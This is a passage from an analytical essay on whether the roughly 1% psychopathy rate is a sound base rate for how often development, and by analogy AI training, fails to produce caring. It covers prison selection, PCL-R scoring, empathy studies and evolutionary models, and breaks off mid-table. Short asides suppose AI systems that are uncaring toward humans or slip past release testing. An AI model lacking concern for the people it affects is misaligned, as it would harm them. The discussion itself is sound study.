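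Sex explains part of the 25-fold difference. Men made up 96% of prisoners in England and Wales, and men are also more likely than women to be psychopaths. If 1.5% of men and 20% of male prisoners are psychopaths, then psychopathic men are about 16 times as likely as other men to be in prison.

Counting prisoners on a single day makes this selection stronger because it overrepresents people who spend more time in prison. Someone who spends five years of a decade inside is ten times as likely to be there on the day of the survey as someone who spends six months. Coid and colleagues found that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores had been to prison more often and had more days added to their sentences for misconduct. A survey of newly convicted people would presumably find a lower rate of psychopathy than a survey of current prisoners.

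High scorers are mostly in prison for crimes other than killing. In the English survey, they were more likely than other prisoners to be there for theft and less likely to be there for drug offences. Coid and colleagues concluded that high scorers were often serving time for common, petty crimes.

If prison itself made people psychopathic, the high rate there would partly be a result of imprisonment rather than selection. The English data were collected at a single point in time, so they can't rule this out. But high scorers tended to have appeared in court at a younger age, which suggests that much of the pattern was there before they went to prison.

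The filter also affects what researchers know about psychopaths in general. Most studies have used prisoners, because prisons contain many psychopaths and keep good files on inmates. On the round numbers above, those studies describe the tenth of psychopaths who are locked up. The other nine tenths may be better at controlling themselves, luckier, or less inclined to break the law.

### How a criminal record raises the score

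The PCL-R gives points for crime, which makes the comparison between prisoners and everyone else partly circular. Three of its twenty items are juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release (for example, for breaking parole) and criminal versatility, meaning a record of many kinds of offence. Together they are worth up to 6 of the 40 points.

Suppose two men each score 26 on the other seventeen items. One has a long and varied criminal record and gets all 6 extra points, for a total of 32. The other has never been arrested and stays at 26. The two may be equally callous, but only the first counts as a psychopath, and he is also the one likely to be in prison.

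Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Psychopathy and offending behaviour*, by Roberts and Coid, reports that some regard crime as a consequence of the psychopath's abnormal personality, while others regard it as a symptom of psychopathy. If crime is a symptom, the items about crime belong in the test. If it is a consequence, it is circular to count crime as evidence of the personality and then use the personality to explain the crime. To estimate how often people fail to care about others, it seems better to treat crime as a consequence, because a person can commit many kinds of offence and still love their family, or be entirely heartless without breaking the law.

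The circularity accounts for only part of the difference between prisoners and other people. The male prisoners in England and Wales averaged 15 points out of 40, or 38% of the maximum. Without the five antisocial items, which include the three above, they averaged 10.6 out of 30, or 35%. They averaged 28% on the interpersonal and emotional items alone. American adults in the community sample that Neumann and Hare analysed in 2008 averaged only 11% on the screening version, including its antisocial items. The comparison is rough because the tests and countries differ, but the prisoners scored well above the community average even on items that aren't about crime.

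Small changes in scores affect the share of people above a cut-off more than they affect the average. Someone who scores 32 with a full criminal record would drop below the cut-off of 30 by losing 3 points, and many of the people above a high cut-off are usually close to it. So the criminal items could greatly change the percentage of prisoners who count as psychopaths while barely changing the average difference between prisoners and other people.

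Gillespie and colleagues call a similar problem "criterion contamination". They pooled the results of ten meta-analyses, with about 77,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and measures of dangerousness such as violence, aggression and reoffending. A test that already counts past antisocial behaviour will tend to inflate such a correlation. However, the correlation was higher for questionnaires that people fill in about themselves than for clinicians' ratings, which draw on criminal records. That is hard to explain if the records create the whole link. (It may only mean that people who are willing to call themselves callous are also willing to call themselves aggressive.)

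### Psychopaths in management

Promotion to management might select for psychopaths, as imprisonment does. Someone who is charming, fearless and untroubled by other people's distress could do well in a competition for power.

The best-known evidence comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Babiak consulted for seven American companies, which had chosen 203 managers, executives and other staff for management training. He rated each of them on the PCL-R, using interviews, personnel files and conversations with colleagues. Eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more. When the researchers converted the scores to the screening version's scale, 3% of the group scored 18 or above, compared with 0.2% of an American community sample.

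The British Psychological Society describes the evidence for higher rates of psychopathy in business as tentative. It notes that the commonly quoted figure of 3% of managers comes from a single study, and considers Babiak's results perhaps the clearest support for the general idea. His results are still imprecise, because eight cases among 203 people give a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8%. Babiak also did all the ratings himself, and the companies were not a random sample.

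Babiak's result also depends on the scoring. He left out two of the criminal items, revoked release and criminal versatility, because they did not apply to these people, and scaled up the remaining 18 items to a total out of 40. This is standard practice, but it means that 27 points on those items were enough to reach the cut-off of 30. The published results imply that only three people, or 1.5%, would have reached it if he had scored the two items as zero. A law-abiding manager could therefore qualify with fewer points than a law-abiding person scored on every item. Which method is fairer depends on whether a clean record is evidence of a conscience or only of having had better options than crime.

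Comparing the managers' average scores with those of the male prisoners in England and Wales shows that the two groups differ in kind as well as in degree:

| Type of item | Maximum | Prisoners | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 8 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| Lack of guilt and empathy, shallow emotion, blaming others | 8 | 2.65 | 0.78 |
| Impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle | 10 | 4.67 | 0.68 |
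| Antisocial behaviour | 10 (6 for managers) | 4.41 | 0.20 |

The managers were about as manipulative and grandiose as the prisoners, but on average they were much less cold. Different people rated the two groups in different settings, so a small difference would not be meaningful, but the difference in coldness is large. A general lack of concern for others does not seem to be what got these people into management.

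Psychopathy also didn't seem to help people advance further within the sample. Scores were unrelated to rank or to whether the company considered someone to have high potential. Colleagues rated high scorers as better communicators (a correlation of 0.33) but much worse team players (−0.71), and their performance appraisals were also worse (−0.41). Several high scorers still held senior positions, including two vice-presidents among the nine people who scored 25 or more. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a newer meta-analysis that also linked psychopathic traits to poorer performance and more harmful behaviour at work.

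### How strongly leadership selects for psychopathy

In 2019 Landay, Harms and Credé published a meta-analysis of studies on psychopathy and leadership. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that people with psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become leaders, but they are slightly less effective as leaders and their employees strongly dislike them. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, the tendency to become leaders appeared in men, while women with psychopathic tendencies were rated less effective.

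A single large survey gives an idea of what "slightly" can mean. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (2014), Lilienfeld and colleagues analysed questionnaires from about 3,400 people and found a correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy scores and the number of leadership positions a person had held. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance, which is roughly boldness and social confidence, and close to zero, at 0.05, for coldheartedness.

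A correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy and leadership does not raise the rate of psychopathy among leaders much. Suppose that both traits are normally distributed and that the top 1% on psychopathy count as psychopaths. Then about 1.7% of the top 10% on leadership would be psychopaths, and about 2.3% of the top 1%. About 0.5% of adults are in prison. For 20% of them to be psychopaths, the correlation between psychopathy and whatever leads to imprisonment would have to be about 0.55. So if these numbers are anywhere near right, imprisonment selects for psychopathy far more strongly than power does.

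How strongly organisations select for psychopathic traits may depend on who is choosing. According to UBC Sauder's *Why ruthless characters rise at work and why some managers choose them* (2026), supervisors with self-serving goals are more likely to hire manipulative and callous people, often to do their "dirty work", and dominance-oriented leaders see more value in such subordinates. An average across all organisations could therefore hide some in which callousness is a real advantage. Landay and Harms also found signs that leaders might be most effective with moderate psychopathic tendencies, perhaps because boldness helps with difficult decisions.

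Some occupations select for psychopathic traits and others select against them, partly because people choose their jobs. In an online survey of 5,400 people in Britain, the psychologist Kevin Dutton found that company chief executives, lawyers, surgeons, priests and chefs were among the ten occupations with the highest levels of psychopathic traits. Nurses, care assistants and teachers were among the ten with the lowest. The survey measured traits and did not diagnose anyone, so it doesn't show how many surgeons are psychopaths.

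### Which rate to use

A prison psychologist assessing a new inmate should start from the rate of psychopathy in prison, and a company appointing a manager should start from whatever the rate is among similar candidates. They can do this without knowing how people in those groups became psychopaths, as long as the new person was selected in the same way as the group.

The population rate is the base rate for judging how reliably human development produces people who care about others. Every adult is a result of that process, so the count must include prisoners and everyone else in proportion to their numbers. A fifth of American prisoners are psychopaths, but that doesn't strengthen the pessimist's argument from the one percent population rate, because courts chose those prisoners partly for behaviour that psychopathy makes more likely. Counting only nurses would bias the estimate in the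 other direction.

The filtered rate does matter for estimating how much harm uncaring people do, because that depends on where they end up. A few psychopaths in powerful positions can do more damage than many in prison. Similarly, the share of AI systems that are uncaring after training could differ from the share among those a company releases after testing.

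## Does a diagnosis of psychopathy show that caring is missing?

The 1% figure comes from surveys that counted people who scored above a cut-off for psychopathy. The argument from one percent treats these people as lacking working prosocial motivation, but only one of the PCL-R's twenty items, worth 2 of the 40 points, is about callousness and lack of empathy. So some people above the cut-off may care about others, and some people well below it may not.

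### Scoring above 30 while still caring

The PCL-R's four emotional items (lack of guilt, lack of empathy, shallow emotion and blaming others) are worth 8 points in total. The other items are worth 32, so somebody could in principle score zero on all four and still reach 30 by being dishonest, grandiose, impulsive and often in trouble with the law.

Such a person probably doesn't exist, because the traits tend to occur together, and an assessor who has read about years of lying and exploitation will rarely give a zero for guilt. Milder versions are plausible. Someone with 26 points from the other sixteen items needs only 1 point out of 2 on each of the emotional items to reach 30, and a 1 hardly means the person cares about nobody. Clinicians also find remorse and empathy difficult to score reliably, according to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of recent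 research.

If most people above the PCL-R cut-off lack concern, they should also respond less to other people's feelings on other tests. They do on some, but the differences are small to moderate.

*The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) pools 13 studies of how well adults can name the emotion on a face. People with high psychopathy scores did worse by 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.41). The gap might be larger among people with a full diagnosis, because in over half of the studies that used the PCL-R and reported scores, the high-scoring group averaged below the diagnostic cutoff of 30. But naming a fearful expression tests understanding, and the man who took his neighbour's savings could do it without caring about his neighbour.

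Broader tests of emotional response give an even weaker result. Researchers pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, that had used one of Hare's checklists alongside a questionnaire. They found a correlation of −0.01 between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks (95% interval −0.11 to 0.09). The correlation for Factor 1 traits was also near zero, at 0.02. However, the tasks varied, and they included gambling games that don't involve anyone else's feelings.

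The measure closest to prosocial motivation is empathic concern, a questionnaire scale on which people rate how much compassion they feel for someone who is suffering. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles on psychopathy and emotion, with 15,016 participants. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with empathic concern and −0.22 with taking other people's perspective. The first correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

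Three quarters of their samples came from the general population, where researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure psychopathy too. People who readily admit to one bad trait may readily admit to others, which would inflate the correlation. But the link also appears when assessors rate psychopathy, so this can't be the whole explanation. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, men with higher Factor 1 scores on the PCL-R reported less empathic concern. Once the researchers adjusted for the overlap between the two empathy scales, Factor 1 was linked only to low concern and Factor 2 only to poor perspective-taking. The Factor 1 score is therefore a better guide to missing concern than the total score.

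### What a moderate difference means

Suppose that people with the diagnosis average 0.5 standard deviations below everyone else on some measure of emotional response, and that scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread. The average undiagnosed person is then 0.5 standard deviations above the middle of the diagnosed group. About 31% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 31% of the diagnosed group still respond more than the average undiagnosed person. The same calculation for other differences gives:

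| Difference between the groups (standard deviations) | Share of the diagnosed group above the undiagnosed average |
|---|---|
| 0.24 (naming emotions on faces) | 41% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.6 (roughly, self-reported concern) | 27% |
| 1.0 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2% |

Counting diagnoses of psychopathy would count the people who lack concern only if diagnosed people differed from others near the bottom of the table, but the differences researchers have found are near the top.

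We also can't tell from an average difference how many people lack the response altogether. A gap of 0.5 standard deviations could mean that everyone with the diagnosis responds a little less than other people, or that a quarter of them respond 2 standard deviations less and the rest respond normally. In the second case, counting every diagnosis as a failure of caring would be wrong for three quarters of the people diagnosed.

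The correlation of −0.29 leads to a similar conclusion. If psychopathy and empathic concern are both normally distributed, about a fifth of the people in the top 1% for psychopathy report more concern than the average person, and only about 5% are also in the bottom 1% for concern. Noise in questionnaires weakens correlations, so the true overlap is probably larger, but it would have to be about 20 times larger for the two groups to be the same people.

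### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

The philosopher of science Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen thinks the problem is much more fundamental. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that the evidence does not support the most common claims about psychopaths. He listed five of these claims on *Big Brains*, a University of Chicago podcast: that psychopaths are extraordinarily dangerous, that they are untreatable, that they have a moral deficit such as a lack of empathy, that the condition has a basis in the brain, and that scientists can explain it well.

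Larsen says the PCL-R selects people without measuring anything, because those it selects don't differ from other people on independent tests. He thinks clinicians are seeing real problems that have more ordinary explanations. His example is the fifteen patients described by Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of a psychopath. Larsen thinks a modern reader would see them as traumatised veterans, addicts, and women who didn't conform to the social norms of the American South. If he is right, some of these patients may have cared about other people as much as anyone does.

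Only the third of the five claims matters for the argument from one percent. Larsen and three colleagues tested it in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), a review of 66 studies covering 5,711 people rated on one of Hare's checklists. Of the 1,672 results, 89% showed no statistically significant relation between psychopathy and empathy. The reviewers could not calculate a meaningful average effect, partly because more than a third of the studies left out necessary statistics.

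Counting non-significant results is a crude way to test for an effect, since small studies usually miss small effects. The studies averaged 87 participants. At that size, a true correlation of −0.1 would be non-significant about 85% of the time, and a true correlation of −0.3 about 20% of the time. So an 89% share of non-significant results is far too high for a strong relation, but roughly what we would expect if the relation were very weak, or if there were none and researchers had reported some flukes. High-powered studies should also detect a real effect more often than low-powered ones, but Larsen and his colleagues found a higher share of non-significant results in the high-powered studies (89%) than in the low-powered ones (81%).

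Larsen's argument about the brain is more about how scientists report evidence. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* describes a study of 38 papers that used MRI to look for differences in brain structure. About 64% of their 791 results were null, but on average, only 9% of the results mentioned in the 45 review articles on the subject were null. Those reviews make the evidence look much more consistent than it is. Still, a null result doesn't show that a person cares about others, since nobody knows what a lack of concern should look like on a brain scan.

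Larsen seems to overstate the case on dangerousness. He says that if released offenders put on red shirts when they had committed another crime within five years, we could not see whether the psychopathic or the non-psychopathic group had more red shirts. But Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 with dangerousness. For groups of equal size, that is roughly equivalent to red shirts on 64% of the psychopathic group and 36% of the other, which would be easy to see. The correlation was lower for clinicians' ratings, so the real difference is probably somewhere between Larsen's claim and these figures. Even if psychopathy predicted crime perfectly, though, we still would not know whether the people committing it lacked concern or only self-control.

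### Replies to Larsen

Ava Green, a forensic psychologist, accepts most of Larsen's evidence about empathy but not his conclusion. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, Green suggests that the empathy tests may be at fault. The tests involve recognising facial expressions, interpreting photographs of eyes, or responding to imaginary scenarios. A person can do well on all of these and still feel no concern for someone whose money he wants. Green thinks psychopathic people may have some basic empathy and be able to switch it off when that suits them.

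Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which Arbuckle and Shane asked 22 parolees to try to feel more concern while looking at pictures of people in pain. Activity rose in brain areas associated with sharing other people's feelings, and it also rose when the researchers looked only at the men with high PCL-R scores. "Missing" may therefore be the wrong word, because these men may be able to feel concern but seldom want to. *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* (Dolan, 2026) reports on newer research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits may share others' emotions less in face-to-face conversation, even if they identify those emotions accurately.

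If tests missed differences only because they were artificial, though, those differences should appear in everyday life. In *Socioaffective Dynamics of Psychopathy in Daily Life*, Vize and colleagues (2026) studied two groups, totaling about 300 adults, selected to have more psychopathic traits than usual. They repeatedly asked participants about their feelings and dealings with others throughout their days. People with higher psychopathy scores felt more hostile, but psychopathy rarely changed how a person's feelings and social experiences affected each other.

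*Clinical Psychological Science* published commentaries on the study. *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research* agrees that there was minimal evidence for the expected effects, at least outside prison, but argues that the research is still useful for preventing harm. *One Step Beyond* suggests that traditional theories may need revision. These are fairly modest defences, since a concept can help predict harm without identifying who cares about other people.

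Other researchers defend the traditional picture more firmly. Most people startle more strongly when they are looking at unpleasant pictures, but *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026) describes it as a consistent finding that offenders with very high Factor 1 scores do not. They also seem to feel less fear while waiting for something painful. But people can feel less threatened themselves and still care about others, as many brave people do.

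Larsen's evidence is strong evidence against the idea that psychopaths can't tell what other people feel. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they care less, because few of these tests measure whether people will give something up for somebody else when nobody is watching. But the burden of proof is on anyone who counts every diagnosis as a failure of caring, and their best evidence is a moderate correlation between psychopathy and self-reported compassion.

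### Uncaring people with low scores

*The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* gives 4 or 5 as a typical PCL-R score in the general population. Someone with full marks on all four emotional items and zero on everything else would score 8, only 3 or 4 points more. Even a completely indifferent person with full marks on all eight Factor 1 items would score only 16 if they had zero on the rest.

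Nobody knows how many such people there are. Green notes that high Factor 1 traits without severe antisocial behaviour may be more common in the general population, while Factor 2 traits are more common in prison. She also suggests that women may express the traits more through manipulation and emotional detachment than through open aggression, so tests developed with male prisoners may miss them.

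Questionnaires are not much help in finding the coldest people. Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2014) point out that people's total scores on the popular psychopathy questionnaires tend to agree well, but their scores for the emotional and interpersonal traits, which matter most here, often agree only weakly or hardly at all. Two researchers who used different questionnaires to look for the coldest 1% of a town could easily pick different people.

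Estimates for the wider group of "dark traits", which includes narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism as well as psychopathy, are roughly 2 to 3%. Under looser definitions than the strict PCL-R cut-off, psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population. About 3% of people who have taken the questionnaire at DarkFactor.org gave sets of answers that would be worrying in someone with influence over very powerful AI. These groups overlap, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once. The online respondents also chose to take the test, and some may have been showing off.

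Individual questions can produce much higher numbers. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with this doesn't show that a person has no prosocial motivation. Some of those who agreed don't believe in hell, and many were presumably thinking of a particular enemy. A woman who wants her violent ex-husband to suffer can still be devoted to her children.

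### Where ordinary caring stops

The same woman also raises a problem for counting everyone without a diagnosis as caring. Most people who are far from meeting the criteria for psychopathy care a great deal about family and friends, less about strangers, and sometimes very little about foreigners, enemies or anyone they profit from. In the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, soldiers mutilated workers, including children, who failed to deliver enough rubber. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1.5 million to 15 million. Running the colony took many soldiers, officials and traders. It is hard to believe that they were all psychopaths, and many of them must have cared about their families at home.

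Individual character still mattered. Leopold's rule was more brutal than that of many other colonial governments, and outrage abroad eventually forced him to give up the Congo. Most of the outraged people had never met anyone from there, so people can care about distant strangers, though much less dependably than they care about their own children.

So the number of people who fail depends on the test. If it is enough to care about somebody, very few adults fail. If people must also care about powerless strangers when doing so requires a sacrifice, the failure rate could be many times higher than 1%. The second test is more relevant to a machine that might one day be much more powerful than people. An AI that cared about us only as much as colonial officials cared about the people they ruled would not be much of a success, even if all those officials had scored below the psychopathy cutoff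 of 30.

### What "one percent fail" can mean

Even if researchers could measure concern for others perfectly, they would still have to decide how little of it counts as a failure. Suppose that lack of concern follows a normal curve:

| Cut-off (standard deviations above average) | Share of people above it |
|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 1.64 | 5% |

Lowering the cut-off score for psychopathy by about 0.7 standard deviations makes the rate five times as high without any change in how much people care. People who score between the two cut-offs are not very different from those just above the higher one, and the distribution of scores has no obvious gap where a cut-off should go.

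Once someone has decided what counts as a failure, the errors on both sides of the diagnosis can be combined. Let *p* be the share of adults with the diagnosis, *a* the share of those people who really lack concern, and *b* the share of everyone else who lack it. The total share of people who lack concern is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *p* at 1%, some illustrative values give:

| Diagnosed people who lack concern (*a*) | Other people who lack concern (*b*) | Total |
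|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.5% |

People diagnosed with psychopathy make up only 1% of adults, so they can add at most 1 percentage point to the share of adults who lack concern for others. That share depends mostly on the other 99%, whom hardly anyone has studied for this purpose. If half of the diagnosed people did care about others, one uncaring person in every 200 of the undiagnosed would bring the total back to about 1%.

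The pessimist can therefore say that up to about 1% of adults have a severe combination of callous, manipulative, impulsive and antisocial traits. This figure doesn't measure how many people lack concern for others. The share who care about nobody at all could well be lower, and the share who care too little to treat a stranger in their power well is probably a good deal higher.

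## Did evolution fail in psychopaths, or has selection kept them?

Natural selection has no aims. A gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more copies of it than other people do, and kindness affects this process only when it changes the number of copies. In the argument from one percent, however, psychopaths are people in whom selection failed to install caring, even after millions of years.

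### Where caring paid

Caring about relatives is the easiest kind of caring to explain, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Full siblings share half of theirs on average. A gene that makes people help their siblings therefore tends to spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, measured in surviving children. For first cousins, who share an eighth, the gain has to be more than eight times the loss.

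Caring about friends and neighbours needs a different explanation. Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, takes one from the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer. A trader who cheats a customer makes more from that one deal, but people who hear about it will go elsewhere. Guilt and affection make cheating unpleasant straight away, which stops people from ruining their reputation for a small gain. These feelings also show in the face and voice, which helps others judge whom to trust.

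On either explanation, caring should have limits. Making a sacrifice for a powerless stranger who can never return the favour does nothing to spread a person's genes if nobody else will hear about it. So the colonial officials in the Congo who loved their families and mistreated the workers were not malfunctioning in evolutionary terms. These explanations give no reason to think that selection favoured humans who care about everyone, though an engineer might want a machine to do so.

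By the same standard, a person who cares about nobody is an evolutionary failure only if that trait lowered fitness, roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that reach later generations. Much of the debate uses Jerome Wakefield's definition of mental disorder, under which a condition is a disorder only if it is harmful and some mechanism has stopped doing what selection shaped it to do.

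Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, accept that psychopathy is harmful but see no good evidence that any mechanism has failed. Psychopaths' brains must differ from other people's, because they behave differently, but a difference is not necessarily a fault. Never reproducing isn't a fault in a worker ant, for example, because she passes on more of her genes by raising her sisters than she would by reproducing.

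Philosophers disagree about whether psychopathy is a disorder. Nadelhoffer and Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2013 that it is one on every plausible definition. *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* (2018) replies that there is good reason to think it is not a disorder on Wakefield's definition.

### Mealey's theory of the successful cheat

Linda Mealey, a psychologist, proposed that selection has kept a small number of sociopaths in the population because cheating is advantageous while it is rare. (She used "sociopath" for people others call psychopaths or antisocial personalities.) Once people judge each other by reputation and signs of feeling, someone can benefit by faking both. A man who seems warm but feels nothing can borrow money, make promises or father a child, and then leave.

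Cheating works best when nearly everyone else is honest, because people are trusting and there are plenty of them to exploit. As cheats become more common, their victims grow suspicious and the cheats run into each other more often. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is an advantage when rare but not when common. It can keep two different types in one species. For example, some male bluegill sunfish build nests and guard the eggs, while smaller males dart into other males' nests and fertilise eggs there. The smaller males depend on having enough nests to raid.

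Mealey thought there were two kinds of sociopath, primary and secondary, and only the primary kind clearly lacks prosocial motivation. Primary sociopaths inherit a temperament that leaves them without guilt, love or empathy, and she expected them to be a small, constant percentage of every culture and social class. Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions but learn to cheat in response to a harsh childhood or poor prospects, so their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions.

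Later writers have developed the idea, including Glenn, Kurzban and Raine in a 2011 review. *Is it good to be bad?* lists the features that make psychopathy seem plausible as an evolved strategy: researchers have reported it in several cultures, it is moderately heritable and stable over a lifetime, and it often serves the person's own interests. Most of these features are weak evidence, since haemophilia is also heritable, lifelong and found around the world, and nobody thinks it is a strategy. Psychopathy differs from haemophilia in that it sometimes benefits the person who has it.

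### How cheating could settle at one percent

A simple model shows how frequency-dependent selection could hold psychopathy at a particular level. Let *p* be the share of cheats in the population. Suppose that a cheat has *a* − *bp* surviving children on average, relative to some standard, and that everyone else has *c*. Here *a* is how well a cheat would do if there were almost no others, and *b* is how quickly cheating loses its value as cheats become common. The two types do equally well when

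*a* − *bp* = *c*

which gives a stable frequency of

*p* = (*a* − *c*) / *b*

If *c* is 1, *a* is 1.02 and *b* is 2, then a very rare cheat has an advantage of 0.02, and the stable frequency is 0.02 / 2, or 1%:

| Share of cheats | Children per cheat | Children per other person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.018 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1.010 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.920 | 1 |

Below 1%, cheats have more children than other people and their share grows. Above 1%, they have fewer and it shrinks.

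This doesn't support Mealey's theory, because the model can fit any rate with suitable values of *a*, *b* and *c*. With the same advantage of 0.02, the stable frequency is 4% if *b* is 0.5 and 0.1% if *b* is 20. Nobody has measured these quantities in a living population, let alone in the ones where humans evolved. Mealey was trying to explain a rate of 3 to 4% in men and under 1% in women, well above what surveys using Hare's checklists have found. The model fits her rates just as easily.

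The model does help explain why Mealey expected the rate of primary sociopathy to be so steady. With the values in the table, and assuming that cheats' children are always cheats, it would take about 110 generations, or over 2,500 years, for the share of cheats to rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. If large, anonymous cities have made cheating more advantageous, gene frequencies have had little time to change. Mealey attributed faster changes to secondary sociopathy.

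Another difficulty is that *p* could just as well be the share of acts that are cheating as the share of people who are cheats. If everybody cheated in 1% of their dealings, each victim would be in the same position as if 1% of people cheated all the time. Mealey recognised that a mixture of strategies can persist in several ways, including one where every individual uses the same mixture. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, a March 2026 report of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with people and computers, favours a version of this, describing a minority of psychopathic actions within a generally cooperative population, whereas most writers have imagined a minority of psychopathic people. If so, frequency-dependent selection could explain why some cheating persists without explaining why anyone is a psychopath.

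### Objections to the game theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators might get 3 points each and two cheats 1 point each, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. If people met at random and played only once, cheats would therefore spread until nobody cooperated, rather than remain a stable minority.

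Mealey's account required cheating to become unprofitable as it spread, which she attributed to reputation and people's freedom to choose their partners. In a commentary listed on PhilArchive, Andrew Colman objected that her two-person game was the wrong model. Some later work has used games with more players. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* uses a public goods game, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them. In one version, selfish risk-takers can come out ahead. This shows that such a strategy is possible, but it doesn't show that real psychopaths follow it.

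Mealey also predicted that sociopaths would do well in such games when partners are assigned at random and change every round, but badly when people choose their partners and play repeatedly. The two studies she knew of had paired sociopaths only with each other, so they could not test this. Mokros and colleagues later found that people with higher psychopathy scores earned more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but success in a laboratory game does not show that they leave more descendants.

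Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis would explain her data equally well. This second objection seems more serious, because finding a small number of psychopaths in every society does little to support her theory if rival theories predict the same.

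### Harmful mutations

A rival explanation is that psychopathy is a failure that persists because new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes old ones. Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance.

Suppose that a single faulty copy of some gene is enough to make a person uncaring. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and each copy has a 0.00001 chance of mutating between parent and child. New mutations then affect 0.00002 of all births. Suppose also that carriers have 10% fewer surviving children than other people, so that selection removes a tenth of the existing cases in each generation. The number of cases stops changing when

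0.1 × (share of people affected) = 0.00002

so the share affected is 0.0002, or 0.02%. One gene is nowhere near enough to produce a rate of 1%, but 50 such genes would do it, if a fault in any of them had the same effect. The number depends on how much the condition reduces fitness:

| Reduction in surviving children | Share affected per gene | Genes needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 10 |
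| 10% | 0.02% | 50 |
| 50% | 0.004% | 250 |

So many genes influence how the brain develops that none of these numbers is absurd. This model therefore fits a rate of 1% as well as Mealey's does, and it is just as flexible.

It is also too simple, because psychopathic traits vary continuously and no single gene causes them. Keller and Miller argued in 2006 that common mental disorders such as schizophrenia reflect slightly harmful mutations in very many genes. In this polygenic version of the theory, everybody carries some of these mutations, and people with the disorder are mostly those who inherited an unusually heavy load.

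Mutations with small effects last much longer. One that reduces its carriers' number of children by 10% passes through about ten people on average before it disappears, while one that reduces it by 0.1% passes through about a thousand. Selection can therefore work against uncaring people in every generation and still leave a steady supply of them. The lack of an obvious gap between normal and psychopathic scores doesn't favour either side. A polygenic theory would explain it, but Mealey also thought that many people had some of the genetic disposition and that primary sociopaths were at the extreme.

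### By-products

Psychopathy might instead be a side effect of another trait that selection favoured. Blood, for example, is red because the molecule that carries oxygen is red, and the colour itself does nothing for us. Biologists sometimes call such by-products spandrels, after the triangular spaces left over between adjacent arches.

Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012) suggest in *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?* that psychopathy could be a by-product in this sense. As Krupp and colleagues read the theory, selection shaped a drive for dominance, and psychopathy is one of the results. One can imagine a similar explanation based on fearlessness. Moderately bold people might have done better than timid ones, and if boldness varies, some people will have more of it than is good for them or their neighbours.

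Krupp and colleagues reply that a by-product has no function, so it cannot fail to perform one. Anyone who wants to call psychopathy a disorder would still have to find a faulty mechanism behind it. That seems right under Wakefield's definition of disorder. But a by-product is not a strategy either, so if psychopathy is a by-product, there is no reason to expect psychopaths to have done well.

The by-product view also points to a weakness in the claim that psychopathy is an adaptation. Even defenders of that claim, such as Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, consider extreme psychopathy almost certainly dysfunctional, just as a bone can be too dense. They think the typical form is the adaptation. But a cut-off of 30 on the PCL-R is meant to pick out the extreme, so even if selection favoured moderate callousness and boldness, the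 1% who reach the cut-off might still be cases where the mechanism went wrong.

### Are psychopaths more often left-handed?

The 1% figure doesn't show which of these theories is right, so researchers have looked for other signs that something went wrong in psychopaths' development, such as differences in handedness. About 90% of people are right-handed. Those who aren't are somewhat more likely to have had a low birth weight or a difficult birth, and they are more common among people with schizophrenia. If psychopathy results from disturbed brain development, psychopaths should be less likely than other people to be right-handed.

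Pullman and colleagues combined 16 samples with 1,818 people in total. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that more of the psychopathic group were left-handed or mixed-handed:

| Comparison | People | Difference (95% interval) | Adaptation view predicts | Disorder view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
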